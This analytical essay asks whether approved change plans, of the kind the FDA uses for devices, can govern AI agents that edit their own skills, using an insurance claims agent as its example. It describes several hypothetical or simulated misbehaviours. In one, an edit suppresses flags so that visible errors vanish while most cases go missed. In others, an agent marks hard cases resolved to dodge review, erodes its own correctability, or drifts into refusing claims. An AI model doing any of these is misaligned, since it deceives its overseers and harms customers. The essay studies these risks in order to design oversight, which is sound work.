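The rule based on visible errors failed because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the others. An edit that stopped the software from flagging cases made the visible errors disappear, while most missed cases went unnoticed. In one scenario, the software ended up missing 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged.

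In the third row, nobody updated the tests after a rule changed, so the software rejected the exactly correct edit 470 times because the test answers still followed the old interpretation. Even with current answers, the 0.5% limit was too strict for the hardest changes, and the software failed to recover in half of those runs. Raising the limit to 1% solved the problem in those runs without letting in a harmful edit.

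Akhtyamov argues that a provider could write the permitted edits, the library of replacements and the acceptance rule into its technical documentation and so use the exemption in Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act. No supervisor has reviewed the design. The argument is plausible for his simulation, where the provider could list every version the software might reach, but an agent that writes free text could produce far more versions than anyone can list. The simulation also used simple programs instead of language models, and the library already contained the correct replacement. The absence of harmful edits is weak evidence, as Akhtyamov acknowledges, because he checked for harm on cases very similar to those used for acceptance.

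In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes its own rules of behaviour, but a system outside the agent decides which ones to keep. A rule applies provisionally during testing. It becomes permanent only if it fixes the failure that prompted it and doesn't reduce performance on a protected set of cases by more than a fixed margin. The system also retests all the active rules together. Tayebati and colleagues found that edits which helped in one place did enough harm elsewhere to affect which ones the system accepted, so the insurer is right to test the whole library as well as each edit.

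### Does the model fit?

The argument that change plans can govern self-editing agents rests on five premises:

1. People can describe the changes in advance.
2. Fixed tests can judge the changes.
3. The agent's purpose stays constant.
4. The author of a change does not control its test.
5. Someone can enforce the plan.

If all five are true, approval in advance should control self-edits about as well as it controls planned updates to a device.

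Describing changes in advance seems to defeat the point of an agent that invents procedures. A list precise enough to test will leave out the inventions, and the committee would learn very little from a vague one. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) sorts the changes that software developers make to agent skills into 60 types under six themes, so it is at least possible to name the types. But the study sorted the changes after developers had made them, and one frequent type adds triggers to a skill, which widens the range of situations in which an agent uses it.

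The best reply is that a plan doesn't have to cover everything. If 20 of the insurer's 30 weekly edits are listed repairs, a person has to review only the other ten, or two each working day. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for every new skill, after tests in an isolated environment. The insurer could manage that, though the most inventive edits would never be approved in advance. A company whose agent made thousands of edits a week would not have enough reviewers.

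Fixed tests go out of date, as Akhtyamov's outdated answers show. A change plan can't easily avoid this, because the insurer needs the tests to stay fixed while it judges edits but to change when the rules for claims change. The plan can let people update the test answers on a set timetable and treat each update as a change to the plan itself. This is slow, but the rules for claims probably change much less often than the agent proposes edits.

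Tests of present performance also can't detect one kind of damage. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), an agent can edit itself in ways that preserve its current competence but make it harder to correct later. For example, the claims agent might stop recording why it asked for a document. It would answer all 500 test emails as well as before, but staff would struggle to trace its next mistake. The insurer can prevent this edit by keeping the logging software outside the agent's reach and testing the notes as well as the replies, but it can't protect means of correction that it hasn't thought of.

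The plan assumes that the agent's purpose stays constant, but a series of edits can change the purpose even if no single edit does. The agent might first ask for receipts, then ask again when they are unclear, and later stop forwarding claims until every receipt is perfect. Customers would give up, and the agent would in effect be refusing claims, which it never had the power to do. The insurer can state which outcomes the agent must not cause and measure them, for example by tracking the share of claims that never reach an employee. This would detect the change if someone chose the right measure. It works better for an agent that handles claims emails than for a general office assistant, which has no narrow purpose to compare with.

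On the fourth premise, keeping the agent away from the test files is easy, but the agent can still influence the evidence. In Akhtyamov's simulation, edits that reduced the number of flags also reduced the number of mistakes analysts saw, without access to a test. The claims agent could have the same effect by marking difficult emails as resolved, if staff reviewed only the unresolved ones. The draft plan avoids this by drawing test emails at random from all closed cases, including those no employee has looked at.

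The insurer could save labour by having a language model mark the tests, but then it would have to show that the model marks them well. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. It proposes that when a model selects an update under an authorized plan, the maker should also document an independent clinical evaluation. The insurer's equivalent is having staff label 500 emails a week, which takes about 42 hours. A device maker also runs its own tests, so even the FDA's scheme meets this premise only in part. But a device maker is legally required to keep honest records, and the people who fail to do so can be identified.

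For an agent outside medicine, the weakest premise is that someone will enforce the plan. The FDA can have a device seized, but the insurer's committee works for the company that saves money by using the agent. The committee could keep widening the plan whenever the agent reached the plan's limits. Outside rules may not prevent this. Akhtyamov notes that when American bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026, they left generative and agentic AI out of its scope. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that governance documents are fairly clear about the expected evidence, such as traceable changes and monitoring after release, but much less specific about how an agent's developer should present its logs or decide when to validate it again.

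Software can enforce part of the plan. If the agent has no permission to write to the live library, it can't install an edit that failed. Akhtyamov's system records every decision before release and links the records, so deleting or reordering one leaves a trace. All 540 logs from his experiments passed a check for such tampering. However, even a perfect log of edits doesn't show that a supplier has replaced the underlying language model, and it can't stop a committee from approving a bad plan. To prevent that, the insurer needs an outsider with the power to reject the plan, such as a regulator or an independent auditor.

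### Limits on edits and limits on effects

The insurer could drop the list of permitted edits and instead limit what the edited agent can do. The agent could then write any skill, as long as it used only the four existing tools, read only the current customer's file, wrote only to that customer, and never paid, refused or closed a claim. Each new library would still have to pass the tests.

Both approaches allow the new form layout but not the payment tool or the change to the acceptance test. They differ on new skills that use permitted tools. Under the list, the committee has to consider each one. Under the limits, the agent could start using a skill for requesting photographs of damage as soon as the library passed the acceptance test, but the limit on recipients would block the skill for contacting witnesses. A limit on tools alone would have allowed the witness skill, and the limit on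 recipients exists only because someone foresaw the problem.

Limits on effects are easier to enforce automatically. Software can block an email to an unknown address without understanding why the agent wrote it, but somebody has to judge whether an edit only rewords an instruction. The limits also apply when an edit has consequences that its author didn't expect. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) calls for similar controls on which tools medical agents may use and which actions need approval, along with predefined procedures for updates.

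The limits cannot prevent harm that stays inside them. The agent that wears customers down with requests for receipts sends only permitted emails to permitted people. The tests are supposed to catch such behaviour, but a new skill may do something that none of the 500 test tasks involves. There is also little experimental evidence on how well limits hold over a long series of edits. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), AI models changed the rule by which six software modules jointly accept or reject proposals. The fixed constraints held and the number of accepted proposals rose from two to three, but this was a single edit.

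European product law already judges changes partly by their effects. According to CERRE's summary of the European Commission's guide to product rules, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so requires new protective measures. Draft guidance on the EU's cybersecurity law includes a similar test of whether a software update opens new ways to attack a product. But in both cases someone applies the test to a change that already exists, whereas the insurer's committee would be approving edits that the agent has not yet written.

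Whether such an approval is still a change plan depends on whether the "boundaries or guardrails" the FDA mentions for automatic updates can replace a list of modifications. The agency offers them in addition to the list, and its guidance says that, to authorize a plan, it must reach a decision about the device "including each modification specified" in the plan. Reviewers can't do that for a skill that doesn't exist yet. On this reading, an approval that sets limits on effects alone would be a broader licence than a change plan, because the committee would be authorizing the agent to make changes of its own choosing.

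But every plan for retraining leaves some details of the change unspecified. The maker of a heart monitor can't list its model's new weights in advance, only the aim, the method and the required results. The FDA also says that more comprehensive testing may support a broader set of modifications. Since a plan doesn't have to predict the weights, it seems unfair to require one to predict the exact words of a skill.

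The comparison holds for an edit that serves a known task. The committee doesn't need to know how the agent will reword its instructions for reading repair estimates, because it knows what a correct reading looks like and can test for it. It has no such test for a skill whose task nobody has named. A change plan can therefore include a limit on effects if every permitted kind of edit has its own aim and acceptance criteria. Permission to write any skill within the limits is a licence rather than a change plan, and the committee should grant it on stricter terms, with an expiry date, continuous monitoring and no access to actions that staff can't reverse.
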